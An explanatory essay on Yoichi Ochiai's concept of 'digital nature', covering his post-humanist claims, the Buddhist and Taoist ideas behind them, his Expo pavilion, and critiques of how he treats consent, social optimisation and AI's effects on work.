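# Yoichi Ochiai on post-humanism and the merging of humans and AI

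## What does Yoichi Ochiai mean by "digital nature"?

Yoichi Ochiai (落合陽一, born 1987) is a Japanese computer scientist and media artist who directs the Research and Development Center for Digital Nature at the University of Tsukuba. Much of his research uses sound and light to make images with some physical substance. In 2012, as a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, he made a display screen from a soap film by vibrating it with ultrasound so that it scattered light. The press coverage started his career as Japan's "modern-day magician". He completed his doctorate and joined Tsukuba in 2015. He also founded a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, to bring his research to market, and produced the mirrored null² pavilion at the 2025 Osaka Expo. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yoichi Ochiai*, he advises Japanese government bodies on intellectual property and digital reform.

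"Digital nature" (計算機自然, literally "computer nature") is Ochiai's name for an environment in which people, things, living nature, computers and data are so closely connected that nobody can tell natural from artificial. In *null²*, a paper on the pavilion, Ochiai (2025) calls it "a new vision of nature beyond anthropocentrism". He wants to get beyond human-centred humanism (his own word is 人間中心主義, human-centrism), the view that human beings are the measure of value and the proper directors of technology. Post-humanism is the view that humans are one kind of agent among many and should not be the centre of ethics or of our picture of the world. Transhumanism, by contrast, is the project of enhancing human beings through technology, usually still with human flourishing as the goal. The singularity is a predicted point after which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world faster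 than people can foresee.

### An image made of matter

The idea came out of laboratory work, and it is easier to understand from one device, Pixie Dust, than from most of its definitions. Ochiai and his colleagues presented Pixie Dust in 2014 at the computer-graphics conference SIGGRAPH. It draws pictures in the air with small beads. Arrays of tiny loudspeakers send ultrasound into an empty space, and a computer sets each speaker's phase, the point in the cycle at which its wave starts, so that the waves overlap into a standing wave. This wave has fixed points, called nodes, where the force of the sound holds up a light object. *LeviCursor* (2020), a paper on levitation, describes the result as a grid of nodes. When the computer changes the phases, the nodes move and carry the beads with them.

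When a projector lights the beads, they form a picture. *Levitation Simulator* (2020) mentions mid-air logos and moving products in a shop window as possible uses. According to *LeviCursor*, the set-up could move a particle smoothly in only two dimensions, and the standing-wave method itself restricted how the particle could travel.

The bead in Pixie Dust has weight, but a program controls it as it would a pixel. This combination was the point for Ochiai. In the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research's *A Fulfilling Life in Harmony with Digital Nature*, an interview from August 2025, he recalls wanting to make something that is "both imagery and matter". He seems to have had this wish since childhood. In a lecture that 週プレNEWS published as *落合陽一はいかにして“魔法使い”になったのか？* (2017) ("How did Yoichi Ochiai become a 'magician'?"), he describes playing with 3D graphics on a home computer at eight. He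 noticed that they moved much more easily than mud in a sandpit, and began to wonder how to make real objects move that way.

In *After Expo 2025*, an essay he finished in December 2025, Ochiai (2026) writes that two projects led him to ask whether nature is fixed or whether technology can change it. They were Pixie Dust, which floated beads, and a sister project that used very short laser pulses to make points of light in mid-air. Holograms that people can feel, digital fabrication and the control of living bodies were also appearing, and each let computation act on matter outside the computer. He writes that these gave him the intuition that "nature is computation, and computation is nature" (自然は計算であり、計算は自然である, in translation). He calls this an intuition and offers no derivation.

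### From magic to nature

The term "digital nature" is slightly older than Ochiai's books. He had coined it to name his new laboratory by the time he gave his talk *Towards Digital Nature* (2015) at the Ars Electronica festival on 5 September. *The Age of Magic* (『魔法の世紀』) followed in November, according to the Digital Nature Group's notice *New book is published* (2015).

Ochiai (2017), in *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ* ("From Ubiquitous to Digital Nature"), explains that title. This was a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. The twentieth century, on his account, was the century of the image, when mass media ruled the flow of information. In the present one computers are everywhere, and everything turns into a black box, which to its users amounts to magic. His 2025 essay fills in the comparison behind this. Early humans used fire for its effects without understanding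 the causes, and people today use their devices in much the same way, so that technology, which seemed to have driven magic out of the world, is putting it back. (The essay gives smartphones and large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as examples. The chatbots must be a later addition.)

"Digital nature" was the title of the book's last chapter, and in the 2017 column Ochiai defines it as the stage after ubiquitous computing. He takes the idea of ubiquitous computing from the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wanted computers to spread through our surroundings until people stopped noticing them. In the next stage, Ochiai writes, virtual and material, human and bot, mix until nobody can tell them apart or knows which form of data any given thing is. For "virtual" he uses 実質 ("in effect") instead of the usual Japanese word, 仮想, which suggests something imaginary, so a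 virtual object is no less real to him than a material one. His examples are things his laboratory was building at the time, such as touchable images made with lasers and ultrasound, or wood and metal worked so finely that light passes through. The Digital Nature Group had used nearly the same definition when recruiting students in September 2016.

The 2018 book is more ambitious and harder to follow. Its full title, *デジタルネイチャー 生態系を為す汎神化した計算機による侘と寂*, means roughly "Digital Nature: wabi and sabi from pantheised computers that form an ecosystem". Wabi and sabi are the Japanese taste for plain and weathered things, and "pantheised" suggests computers present in everything, as God is in pantheism. Tanabe (2019) quotes the book at length in *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか*, an article on AI and employment. In the quoted passages, Ochiai predicts that computers will first spread through society and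 then fuse with nature into a new ecosystem that covers the earth. In a denser passage, he defines digital nature as using computing technology to rebuild the "quantisation" that living things invented, and so to update existing nature. Quantisation ordinarily means turning something continuous into discrete steps, but Tanabe takes it to mean processing inside organisms, such as how the eye handles light. Ochiai says this vision has not yet been realised, though he sees early signs of it everywhere.

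Ochiai's definition of digital nature has changed over the years. The 2017 definition centred on what an observer can tell apart. In 2018 the claim was that living things had always been quantising and that computers were to take over the work. By the end of 2025, Ochiai defines digital nature as people, things, nature, computers and data connected with one another, and calls it unavoidable. This definition doesn't mention an observer. These are three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that people will be unable to tell virtual from material or human from bot, that the merger has to happen, and that nature itself computes.

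### Telling things apart

Ochiai's best evidence that the virtual and the material can be hard to tell apart is an artwork he made in 2012, 『花鳥風月の分解法』 (roughly, "How to Take Apart the Beauties of Nature"). It set printed images beside digital ones and supplied a microscope. With the reflections carefully worked out, the two looked the same to the naked eye. Under the microscope, the digital images broke up into pixels and the printed ones into dots of ink. In the 週プレNEWS lecture, he concluded that virtual and material differ only in resolution, and he says this turned him towards digital nature. The 2018 book, in the passages Tanabe quotes, extends this to a thought experiment. If a projector could reproduce all the light in a space as finely as human eyes sample it, a viewer could not tell the projection from the real scene by sight.

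That seems right but incomplete. Anyone who looks through the microscope in the artwork can tell print from screen, so the piece shows only that the distinction depends on the instrument. This is a weaker result than showing that the distinction has disappeared.

Ochiai offers less evidence for his claim about humans and bots. In the column, he says the world is approaching the point where people cannot tell which they are talking to, but he cites no test. Still, he wrote this in early 2017, before the public had large language models to talk to, and the claim looks much less odd now.

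Even if the prediction came entirely true, it would still be a fact about observers. A printed picture and one on a screen can look identical, but that gives no reason to think that ink computes. Nor would it make the merger inevitable. A law requiring bots to identify themselves would restore the distinction between human and bot for most practical purposes, with no change in the technology. If anything, the reverse can be inferred. If nature were computation at every level, an apple and a perfect simulation of one would differ only in resolution, not in kind.

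### Is the merger unavoidable?

In *After Expo 2025* Ochiai calls digital nature an "unavoidable" (translated from 不可避) picture of the future. He gives little argument for this nearby, beyond remarking that the return of magic has been speeding up. His most concrete evidence is in the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research interview. There he cites a 2018 census of life on earth by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, which measured living things by their carbon content and found that plants made up the large majority and humans less than one per cent. He then cites a 2020 study by Elhacham and colleagues, according to which the total mass of human-made things overtook that of living things around 2020. He adds that most artificial objects now contain computers, so "in material terms, we are already living in digital nature".

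The crossover is striking, and it supports part of Ochiai's argument. Made things are no longer a small addition to the living world, and it is reasonable to treat them as part of the environment. But the studies measured mass, and most human-made mass is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. A motorway bridge adds thousands of tonnes to the total and contains hardly any processors. Ochiai connects artefacts to computers only by remarking that most artificial objects contain one, and he gives no source. That may hold for cars and kitchen appliances, but it cannot be true by weight. The comparison also isn't evidence of merging, since roads can outweigh forests without merging with them, and a past crossover doesn't establish what must happen next.

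Ochiai makes a better argument in the same interview. People find a rural landscape "rich in nature" even though humans shaped it, and he thinks they could come to see digital surroundings in the same way. His group made a related point in Ars Electronica's *Naturalization of Technology Towards Japanese Aesthetics*, a 2018 exhibition text, which says that for people in technologically advanced societies, nature is no longer what it was in prehistory. Farmland is a good example of how the concept of nature can stretch. This makes the merger easier to imagine but not unavoidable, because people also decline to extend the concept to some things they build, such as car parks.

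His Digital Nature Group also leaves room for choice, promising on its *ABOUT / CONTACT* page "more various alternatives of future" between humans and machines than the industrial era offered. Perhaps he means that computing is certain to spread but the form it takes is still open. That would also help to reconcile his descriptions of digital nature as unrealised in 2018, already here in August 2025 and an unavoidable future that December. Those descriptions are consistent if digital nature comes in degrees.

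### Does nature compute?

Ochiai draws mainly on biology to support the claim that nature itself computes. The 2018 book compares silicon chips, which calculate with electricity, to nervous systems, which use chemical connections and trains of electrical pulses. It also describes how research on nerves inspired the artificial neural networks behind modern AI. In *Sustainable futures* (2021), he told Lee that there are "digital signals in the neural connections in your brain" and digital processes in DNA, and that "the computational way itself is implemented in nature".

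A modest reading of this is hard to dispute. Some living things handle discrete signals, and computers can describe and steer a great many physical processes. Pixie Dust is a fine demonstration of the steering: a program works out the phases, and the beads go where the calculation puts them. The strong reading, that nature *is* computation, needs more. In Pixie Dust the computer calculates and the air carries pressure waves. That the first predicts the second does not turn the air into a calculator, any more than an accurate tide table turns the sea into an almanac. (The other half of his equation, that computation is nature, is easier to grant, since computers are physical objects and run on physical law.)

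Ochiai does not consistently hold to the strong reading. *Artist Statement* refers to the "similarity" of computers and nature (類似性, in translation). His Digital Nature Group describes digital nature as a combination of "computational resources and non-computational resources", a distinction that would be pointless if everything computed. Tanabe, a mostly admiring reader, had a related difficulty, finding it strange that inorganic machines should take part in an "ecosystem" at all.

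Toru Nishigaki, a professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo who once worked on computers at Hitachi, has a theory of why they are different. He uses it to criticize AI research and loose talk about the posthuman, not to reply to Ochiai. *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, Yamamoto's review of his 2018 book, reports that he also criticizes transhumanism and Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity. But if Nishigaki is right, nature and computation cannot be the same thing.

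Nishigaki, in *The Range of Fundamental Informatics*, starts from autopoiesis, or "self-making", a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living thing continually creates itself, while a machine is allopoietic, meaning that others make it and it makes things other than itself. He concludes from this that the two differ in autonomy. An organism sets its own rules as it lives, so an outside observer can never strictly predict what it will do. A machine gets its rules from outside, and anyone who knows the rules and the input can in principle work out the output. He also ties meaning to living things, because it arises when something an organism does turns out to be useful to it, whereas a computer processes symbols detached from their meaning. In a 2026 interview with 朝日新聞GLOBE＋, *リンゴが何にも言わなくても 人間としての成長とは 西垣通・東大名誉教授に聞く*, he gives the example of a child who says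 "I'm hungry" out of a bodily need, while generative AI calculates a plausible next word from statistics.

On this view, a nerve's pulses may look digital from outside and still not be computation, because nobody set the nerve's rules. One reply is that nobody writes a modern neural network's rules line by line either; the network acquires them in training. Nishigaki, in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is heart or mind), concedes that complexity and opacity make some programs "pseudo-autonomous", but denies that this amounts to the autonomy of an organism. He also argues that organisms are unpredictable in principle, modelling them as closed systems that nobody can fully observe from outside, but it is less clear that he has shown this. Someone who already believes that nature computes will answer that organisms follow rules they did not choose, namely the laws of physics.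 Nishigaki and Ochiai really disagree about which perspective to start from. Nishigaki starts from that of a living being, for which things matter, and Ochiai starts from what an engineer can measure and move. They share a source in Varela's idea of autopoiesis, which Ochiai's 2024 exhibition statement, *滑らかなオントロジーと共鳴するオブジェクト*, places in a line of thought that he sees large language models as embodying.

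Nishigaki does not dispute the prediction about humans and bots. According to Yamamoto, he believes that machines and living things differ in kind, but also that a person talking to networked AI systems cannot tell whether the other party is a machine. This worries him because people could then blame a bad decision on something that cannot be held responsible.

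## Why does he expect human-centred humanism to give way?

Ochiai looks forward to the confusion between humans and machines that worries Nishigaki. In his 2017 column, he writes that the mixing of the two marks a change from human-centrism to a "hybridism" of machines and humans (機械と人間のハイブリッド主義, in translation). He calls this more drastic than "calm technology", Mark Weiser's term for devices that stay at the edge of people's attention until someone needs them. He doesn't explain the comparison, but the difference is probably that calm technology still has a user who benefits from the devices being unobtrusive and decides what they are for, while under hybridism people no longer hold that position automatically.

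In the column, he takes this as far as controlling "the human body itself" (in translation) through visual guidance and muscle signals, which he lists among his laboratory's projects. In such an experiment, the computer moves the person roughly as it moved the bead in Pixie Dust. So humans don't always direct the technology. That doesn't mean they should give up directing it, and someone still has to design the experiment and recruit a volunteer.

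At the end of the column, Ochiai says he wants to create a world beyond human-centrism by jumping back and forth across the boundary between people and machines. (His term for this, 反復横飛び, is the name of a side-step test in Japanese school fitness checks.) Because he is trying to bring about the end of human-centrism as well as predicting it, it is hard to treat his own laboratory's work as independent evidence for the prediction.

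In passages that Tanabe quotes from the 2018 book, Ochiai wants to take apart "modern human existence" (近代的人間存在), by which he seems to mean the kind of person that modern schools, factories and ideas produced. He argues that those ideas rest on language, and that nobody can revise them without getting past its limits. As Tanabe explains it, language compresses information and sorts it into frames. Neural networks offered a way past these limits because they can use statistics to turn images or sounds into other images or sounds without using words. It was reasonable to find this exciting in 2018, but it fits less well now that so many people use language models, which learned from human writing and the frames it contains.

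### Taoist and Buddhist reasons

Ochiai's more philosophical reasons come from East Asian thought, which he applied to a view of the world he already held. In *After Expo 2025*, he writes that when he surveyed a world in which computers and nature had merged, he noticed how well an Eastern outlook worked for interpreting it. Such an outlook can help describe a world without humans at its centre, but that is no reason to expect one. A few lines later he goes further, writing that he based his Expo pavilion on the Heart Sutra not out of personal taste but because such ideas necessarily come with digital nature, though he gives no argument that they must.

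The oldest of the ideas is the "transformation of things" (物化), which he takes from the Taoist classics of Laozi and Zhuangzi. In *Artist Statement*, Ochiai explains it as everything changing and circulating without a fixed form. His emblem for it is the morpho butterfly, presumably because of the best-known story in the *Zhuangzi*. Zhuang Zhou dreams that he is a butterfly, wakes up, and can't tell whether he is a man who dreamed of being a butterfly or a butterfly dreaming of being a man. For Ochiai's purposes, the idea makes "human" one of the many forms that things pass through, much as data in his installations can become sound, light or a solid object. If no form is permanent, there is no obvious reason to put humans at the centre.

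However, the story ends with the remark that there must be some difference between Zhou and the butterfly. Ochiai also keeps a difference, asking in the same statement what cannot be converted into data and describing a longing for mass, the weight that images lack.

Kegon, a school of Buddhism that began in China as Huayan, teaches that things interpenetrate, so that each exists through all the others and none obstructs the rest. The traditional image is a net with a jewel at every knot, each reflecting all the others. Ochiai likens this to a computer network in which the devices at the edge, each holding compressed intelligence and even ethics, connect directly to one another. The net has no central jewel, so in this picture humans have no privileged place.

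Kegon offers an attractive picture of how the world might look without a centre, but actual computer networks are less egalitarian because companies own the servers. A phone sends its owner's data to a company, and the owner cannot look into the company in the same way. A phone that loses its signal is also still a phone, whereas in Kegon a thing cut off from everything else would not be anything.

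The Heart Sutra, a short scripture that many Japanese Buddhists chant, extends the argument to the individual. Its most famous line is "form is emptiness, emptiness is form". Masaaki Miyake, in *脱構築としての『般若心経』* ("The Heart Sutra as Deconstruction"), suggests that readers begin by feeling that their existence comes to them from others. Ochiai takes emptiness to rule out any fixed, substantial self, though it doesn't mean that nothing exists. Denying such a self is his most direct challenge to human-centrism, since it leaves nothing fixed to put at the centre.

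Ochiai's version of the line uses null, a programming term for a missing value: "form is null, null is form" (in translation). In a text on his calligraphy print *ヌル即是計算機自然*, he connects null with being undefined, which is fairly close to the Buddhist idea. In the 2025 essay he explains emptiness as nothingness (無), which is not close to it. An empty self, in Miyake's sense, exists and depends on others, unlike a null entry in a database, which is missing. Miyake also thinks the sutra teaches a critical attitude towards itself, and that interpreters who overlook this turn it into one-sided propaganda. By that standard computers are as empty as people, so emptiness can't be a reason to give computation the place humans vacate.

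Before the pavilion, Ochiai had also borrowed from Pure Land Buddhism, whose followers rely on the Buddha Amida's vow to save them rather than on their own efforts. *Digital Nature, Existence from null to null*, an exhibition text on Yoichi Ochiai Official Portfolio, combines this reliance on "other-power" with object-oriented description, a way of organising programs, and calls the combination "Object-Oriented Primal Vow". This is partly wordplay, but it suggests he wants people to trust something other than their own will.

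These ideas can make the end of human-centrism easier to accept, but they are weaker grounds for expecting it. Japanese Buddhists had been chanting the Heart Sutra for over a thousand years when Japan industrialised, and the country still built the modern society that Ochiai wants to leave behind.

### The pavilion

Ochiai based null², his Expo pavilion, on these ideas. The name repeats "null" to signify double emptiness, and in Japanese the repetition, *nurunuru*, also means "slimy". The pavilion was a reply to Tarō Okamoto's Tower of the Sun, the landmark of the 1970 Osaka Expo. Okamoto had drawn on the Jōmon, Japan's prehistoric hunter-gatherers, while Ochiai drew on the mirrors of the farming cultures that followed. In Pen Online's *Yoichi Ochiai, the artist behind the media art pavilion at World Expo*, he describes the interior as "a digital space capable of transforming the mental state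 of its participants".

Ochiai (2025) explains in *null²* that visitors began by downloading two apps to their phones. One scanned their bodies in three dimensions. The other, Mirrored Body, cloned their voices and built a profile of each person through conversation. Together, the apps created an avatar that looked and sounded like the visitor and talked with them.

At the Expo, visitors first saw a wall of metal-coated resin that reflected them and the sky. Robot arms and loudspeakers bent and shook it, so the reflections moved. Inside, mirrors and lights on the walls, floor and ceiling made the room appear to repeat endlessly. In "Dialogue Mode", the system chose three visitors at random and showed their avatars on a moving screen about two metres high. The avatars spoke in the visitors' voices and drew on their personal information. A large language model handled the conversation, and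 the system turned information it gathered about people's tastes into images and sound. The show also told a story that went from the mastery of fire through religion and science to digital nature.

Ochiai writes that visitors experienced the "symbolic decomposition and reconstitution" of their identities. This connects to the Heart Sutra because a self that a phone can scan and imitate looks less like a fixed thing. The paper doesn't show whether visitors drew that conclusion. He gives no attendance figures and leaves the measurement of visitors' experience to later research. A visitor who has just watched her own double speak on a two-metre screen may well leave feeling more central than before.

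### Ochiai and Shimizu's map

A month after the Expo closed, Ochiai and Takashi Shimizu of Toyo University published *Digital Nature Revisited* (2025), a more cautious account of digital nature. It sorts projects along two axes. The first runs from "anthropocentric" to "object-oriented", according to whether people or non-human things are the main agents or beneficiaries. The second runs from "enchanted" (spiritual or aesthetic effect) to "implemented" (practical use). The paper divides each of the four quadrants into simulated and physical projects.

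| Quadrant | At the centre | Emphasis | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | People | Enchanted | A pilgrimage app that adds digital imagery to real sacred sites |
| Industrial | People | Implemented | A farm that uses sensors and drones to mass-produce crops |
| Symbiosis | Non-human things | Implemented | An urban biodiversity project that treats animals and plants as co-creators |
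| Animism | Non-human things | Enchanted | An installation that combines indigenous ritual with electronics |

The map is useful because it can show that a project falls short of its own aims. Ochiai and Shimizu point out that a work celebrating harmony with nature may turn out to be Industrial if it mainly harnesses nature for people. null² also seems to fall on the anthropocentric side of the map, as a Transcendent work. Artificial life forms inhabited its mirrors, but the visitor's body, voice and preferences supplied much of the content, and the aim was to change the visitor's state of mind.

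Ochiai and Shimizu call the term itself "ambiguously defined" and note that some people see it as a marketing label for interactive art with plants and waterfalls. They hope the ambiguity can be productive. They also admit that their map does not deal fully with surveillance and does not rank projects by how ethical they are.

They warn most sharply against "techno-occultism", the habit of revering advanced computing as an oracle or an all-powerful force, which hides the servers, the workers who process data and the companies that profit. They propose countering it with media literacy, transparent methods and social criticism. They also warn that if powerful corporations or technical elites build these systems, indigenous ideas may become decoration while the people who hold them gain no power. Collecting data on natural sites could also benefit investors more than the people who live there.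 To address these risks, they propose involving local people at every stage, including in deciding how to govern the systems.

Ochiai doesn't always heed the warning. In the essay he finished that December, he imagines AI living in every object like a spirit, with apples that talk about gravity and furniture that whispers philosophy. The passage is charming, but he doesn't mention the companies that would run these objects. His use of the Matagi, traditional hunters of northern Japan, as a model for digital life also raises the question of cultural borrowing.

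### Post-humanist or transhumanist?

Ochiai has post-humanist aims, but his account of how the change will happen is closer to transhumanism. *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, Posthumans and the Possible Alienation of Humans"), a 2023 article in a Hong Kong journal, describes transhumanism as the heir to humanism. By that standard, Ochiai is not a transhumanist, because the aim of his theory is not to make people stronger or longer-lived.

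The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter defines post-humanism more strictly in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*. By his definition, critical post-humanists aim to move beyond humanism, not to replace humans. They question the idea that people are radically different from animals and objects. He classes the popular belief that technology is inevitably turning humans into something else as transhumanist. Ochiai's view that humans and AI will unavoidably merge comes close to that belief.

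Herbrechter also argues that once theorists treat everything as circuits and data, the human being sinks into a flow of information and technology becomes the main force driving evolution. He complains that post-humanist writers often fail to notice that they are supplying ideas to the technology business. This criticism applies to Ochiai, who runs a laboratory and founded a company, more than to most people Herbrechter discusses, though Ochiai is almost certainly aware of the business. Ochiai and Shimizu name the danger themselves, but Ochiai has not explained how the merger he calls unavoidable would escape it.

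### Who consents?

The main objection to giving up human-centrism is that people may lose their individual rights too. People have human rights because they are human, and consent matters because people's bodies and lives are their own. If humans are one kind of agent among many, and the self has no fixed core, it is unclear who holds these rights or who can consent.

The objection proves too much when it is put that broadly. People can sign contracts without settling what a self is, and the law protects them even though their bodies and opinions change all the time. Rights could also rest on the capacity to suffer, which would extend them to animals without excluding people. Herbrechter wants to end human exceptionalism, and he rejects individualism but keeps individuality. He also thinks humans still have a special responsibility to decide in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants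 as possible. A Buddhist can say something similar, since a person who depends on others can still be hurt.

Consent is harder to preserve, because it depends on distinguishing what a person does from what someone else does to them. A volunteer can agree to let a computer steer her legs because everyone involved knows which movements are hers and which are the computer's. Ochiai hopes people will stop being able to tell human from machine. If that happens, the volunteer may no longer know what she is agreeing to, or when the computer has started steering.

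The pavilion had a mild form of this problem. Ochiai writes that the avatar data stayed securely on visitors' phones and that a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, prevented misuse. He also cites UNESCO's recommendations on personal data. These protections depend on the idea that each person owns her face and voice, but the artwork was supposed to dissolve that person's fixed self. They also deal mainly with tampering. He doesn't describe how visitors agreed to let their doubles speak in front of strangers or chat with other people through the app.

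### Optimising a whole society

In the 2018 book, as Tanabe quotes it, Ochiai complains that modern education cuts people into identical blocks so that society can stack them. Computers, he argues, can manage the whole while optimising for each individual. A system with a statistical model of the standard person can calculate how far each person differs from it and allow for the difference. Society could then take people as they are, like stacking apples and bananas without trimming them into boxes. Digital nature would combine the diversity of pre-modern life with modern efficiency.

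This is probably his best argument against humanism as modern institutions have practised it, because they often assumed a standard kind of human. But he appeals to the individual's freedom to be different, which is itself a strongly humanist value. A system can also accommodate people's differences without giving them a say in where it places them. He expects some people to live on something like a basic income while doing short, simple work "under the instructions of machines" (in translation). In the passages Tanabe quotes, he treats the management of a whole society as a gain for diversity and doesn't discuss totalitarianism.

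The legal scholar Takehiro Ohya, in *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and Governance without Personality"), shows what could go wrong, though he is writing about the Japanese government's plan for merging digital and physical space, called Society 5.0, and not about Ochiai. Ohya argues that human beings are the awkward link between the two spaces and that the plan works by bypassing them, so that people matter more as objects of observation than as agents who decide for themselves. He sees benefits, including less waste and a society that can keep running through a pandemic. But he points out that lying, leniency and disobedience have had a legitimate role in government by law. A system that acts on what it observes, without waiting for people to decide, may leave little room for these.

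Ochiai does worry about managed uniformity. He discussed it in a 2019 dialogue with Hirotada Ototake, a writer born without arms or legs, which 週プレNEWS published as *寛容な民主主義か、合理的な管理主義か？* ("Tolerant Democracy or Rational Managed Rule?"). Ochiai imagines a society where everyone does as they like. He fears that Japanese people who can't accept it would produce a populist politician who would govern in the name of reason and leave no room for variety. He says this would be a worse "hell" (地獄). He thinks China is probably heading that way, and mentions the use of IT to score people. Ototake then describes the age as "democracy versus managed rule", and adds that he wants to believe in democracy and supposes that Ochiai does too.

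Later they discuss whether blind children should go to separate schools because it is more efficient. Ochiai says that in Europe the child's right to choose would win, even if everyone were worse off, and he seems to regret that this attitude is weak in Japan. Yet in a system for optimising society, such a right would count as an inefficiency. His solution is for technology to accommodate differences so easily that the conflict seldom arises. That could work for a blind child who wants to attend the local school, but it works less well for someone who doesn't want a computer to measure her at all, because the system needs her measurements before it can accommodate her differences.

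## Why does he not treat AI as a rival, and what does he leave for people to do?

Many people who call AI a threat fear something close to a computer system that measures everyone and works out where they fit. In a passage from the 2018 book that Tanabe quotes, Ochiai writes that the "AI threat theory" (AI脅威論) always comes up, but that something slightly different is happening. Experts, he says, are losing their jobs to AI engineers, not to AI itself. He sees computer scientists moving into every field, and thinks it is wrong to describe this as AI ruling the world.

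His answer is about jobs and doesn't address people's fear of losing control, meaning that they might become unable to correct AI systems or switch them off. He mentions AI ruling the world only to turn to who will do the experts' work. An AI engineer can take over an accountant's job and still not know how to stop a system that has gone wrong.

Jobs were a natural focus in 2018. Tanabe's article discusses a 2013 paper by Osborne, an Oxford researcher, which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were likely to be automated. A later study with the Nomura Research Institute put the figure for Japan at about half. Other researchers split each job into tasks, counted it as lost only if machines could do them all, and arrived at 9 per cent for America. Ochiai's point could be right whichever figure is, but it is little comfort to the expert, who is out of work either way. His point is also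 dated, because AI systems now write a great deal of software and the engineers have the same worry.

### Rivals and rivers

That Ochiai doesn't see AI as a rival is an interpretation, since he doesn't use the word, but it follows fairly directly from how he describes computers. In the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research interview, he describes them "not merely as human tools, but as part of a new natural environment", and people don't usually compete with their environment. In his 2017 column, humans and bots mix until nobody can tell which is which, so there are no clear sides to compete.

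This changes what kind of danger AI might be, but it doesn't make AI safe. People can still need protection from something that isn't their rival, just as they build defences against river floods.

A post on his account at the publishing site note, *Can Digital Nature Distill Souls into Differentiable, Resonant Code?*, suggests another reason, which is that AI models consist of what people have already thought and written. It calls large language models "effectively an echo of human knowledge" and compares them to *alaya-vijnana*, or "storehouse consciousness". In one school of Buddhism this is a deep layer of the mind, where past actions leave seeds that grow into later experience. But a model can still compete with the people whose work it learned from. Translation software can now do much of translators' work for less money because it learned from that work.

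Japan's falling population may also help explain why Ochiai doesn't treat AI as a rival. At a Fujitsu event in 2018, he argued that mass media and modern schooling had made Japanese people uniform because the country expected its population to keep growing, and a uniform crowd is easier to lead. Now that the population is shrinking, he said, Japan has to change everything from education to infrastructure. A machine that can do somebody's job looks less threatening in a country that is running out of workers, although a bookkeeper who loses a job to AI can't easily fill a vacancy for a nurse.

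### Basic income or venture capital

The 2018 book divides future society into two ways of life, "AI+BI" and "AI+VC". BI is basic income, a government cash payment that covers everyone's minimum living costs, and VC is venture capital, investment in risky new companies. In the passages Tanabe quotes, Ochiai expects AI and other technologies to raise production so much that many societies will adopt a basic income or something close to it, such as a redistribution of capital.

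People on the BI side live inside the system that maintains society and do the short, machine-directed tasks it involves. People on the VC side want to get outside the existing framework, and they use computers to save labour, combine human and machine abilities, and produce the next innovation, which keeps the ecosystem lively. Ochiai uses these terms for ways of living, so a person on the VC side need not be an investor.

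Tanabe, who supports basic income only in part, finds the division too simple and doubts that it takes inequality and old age seriously. There is also a missing step. Higher production gives a government more to share out, but the people who own the machines may not want to share it, and Ochiai treats the sharing as a result of the technology. (He is in a good position to fill the gap. According to his author biography on Audible, he sits on a government council on social security.)

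Much of the book's advice to workers, as Tanabe presents it, is about how to reach the VC side. Factories managed people's time, and schools trained them for it. Machines will increasingly do the uniform work, so people have to look for problems that machines can't standardise. He says "computation stress" (演算ストレス) wears out people who work with their heads more than long hours do, and they should learn to manage stress instead of time.

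He also says technology now advances faster than people can learn. A skill can lose its market value quickly, so he recommends having several specialities and updating them constantly. This helps if one skill becomes worthless, but not if they all do. He is more encouraging about beginners, who can use the internet to reach a decent standard whenever they start. Tanabe notices a strict doctrine of personal responsibility in this, since nothing will change for people who don't start now.

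His model worker is the "straw millionaire" of a Japanese folk tale, who ties a horsefly to a straw and trades it for something better, then trades again. Ochiai wants people to take risks on what they are good at, without first searching for their true selves. He thinks who they are will become clear from what they have done. This fits his Buddhist doubts about a fixed self, but the advice is hard to follow for people who would struggle to recover from a failure.

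### Why the matagi?

Ochiai compares life outside the framework to hunting bears, as the matagi of northern Japan do. *White collar workers are agrarian*, by nishio, gives a listener's notes on a 2018 talk in which Ochiai compared industrial society to a farming society and office workers to farmers. Farmers work through set tasks for a future reward, which is stressful, and they relieve the stress at festivals. Ochiai's advice was to "leave the world, hunt bears". In the notes, which may include some of nishio's own thoughts, this means earning money from something enjoyable and pursuing goals that appear suddenly. The hunters would work in small teams and use AI as their weapon.

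In this talk humans are still firmly in charge, because a weapon's owner decides where to point it. By December 2025 the emphasis had moved from the weapon to the forest. In *After Expo 2025*, Ochiai writes that the matagi belonged to farming society, but when they hunted in the winter mountains they used their own vocabulary, followed their own beliefs and became one with the forest. He sees something similar in digital culture, where the lines between author and reader or composer and DJ are blurring. He calls the result "techno-mingei" (テクノ民藝), after the Japanese movement that prized everyday craft, and says he follows it as if he were hunting and gathering. Ochiai expects people to do something close to this with computers, learning to live off what they produce as a hunter lives off a forest he didn't design.

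"Matagi Drive" had already appeared in the title of Ochiai's 2025 report on his Expo pavilion, and PLANETS published a book with that title in 2026. The book's subtitle, 計算機自然の辺縁における脱人間知性的文明論, means roughly "a theory of civilisation beyond human intelligence, at the edges of digital nature". The character translated as "beyond", 脱, suggests getting out of something. Read with the essay, the subtitle seems to describe a civilisation that human intelligence no longer plans, where people live at the edges on what they can find.

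This way of life is appealing, and plenty of people would be happier hunting bears in a small team than working in an open-plan office. But the matagi could go into the mountains because they had a farming society to come home to. In Ochiai's version, machines would do most of the farming, and the hunters would depend on whoever controlled the machines. The essay doesn't discuss what happens when there isn't enough hunting for everyone.

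### People as choosers

Ochiai described the division of work more exactly in August 2025, in the caption to a diagram he made for the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research interview. He said society is leaving behind an era in which people and machines make things together. In the era of digital nature, machines with AI will carry out designs by themselves, and "humans select from the outcomes provided".

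Today a designer draws a chair with the help of software, and a factory makes it. In Ochiai's picture, an AI system would design and make a hundred chairs, and a person would pick one. That person is better placed than the BI worker in the 2018 book, who follows a machine's instructions. Perhaps the same person would choose a chair at home and follow instructions at work.

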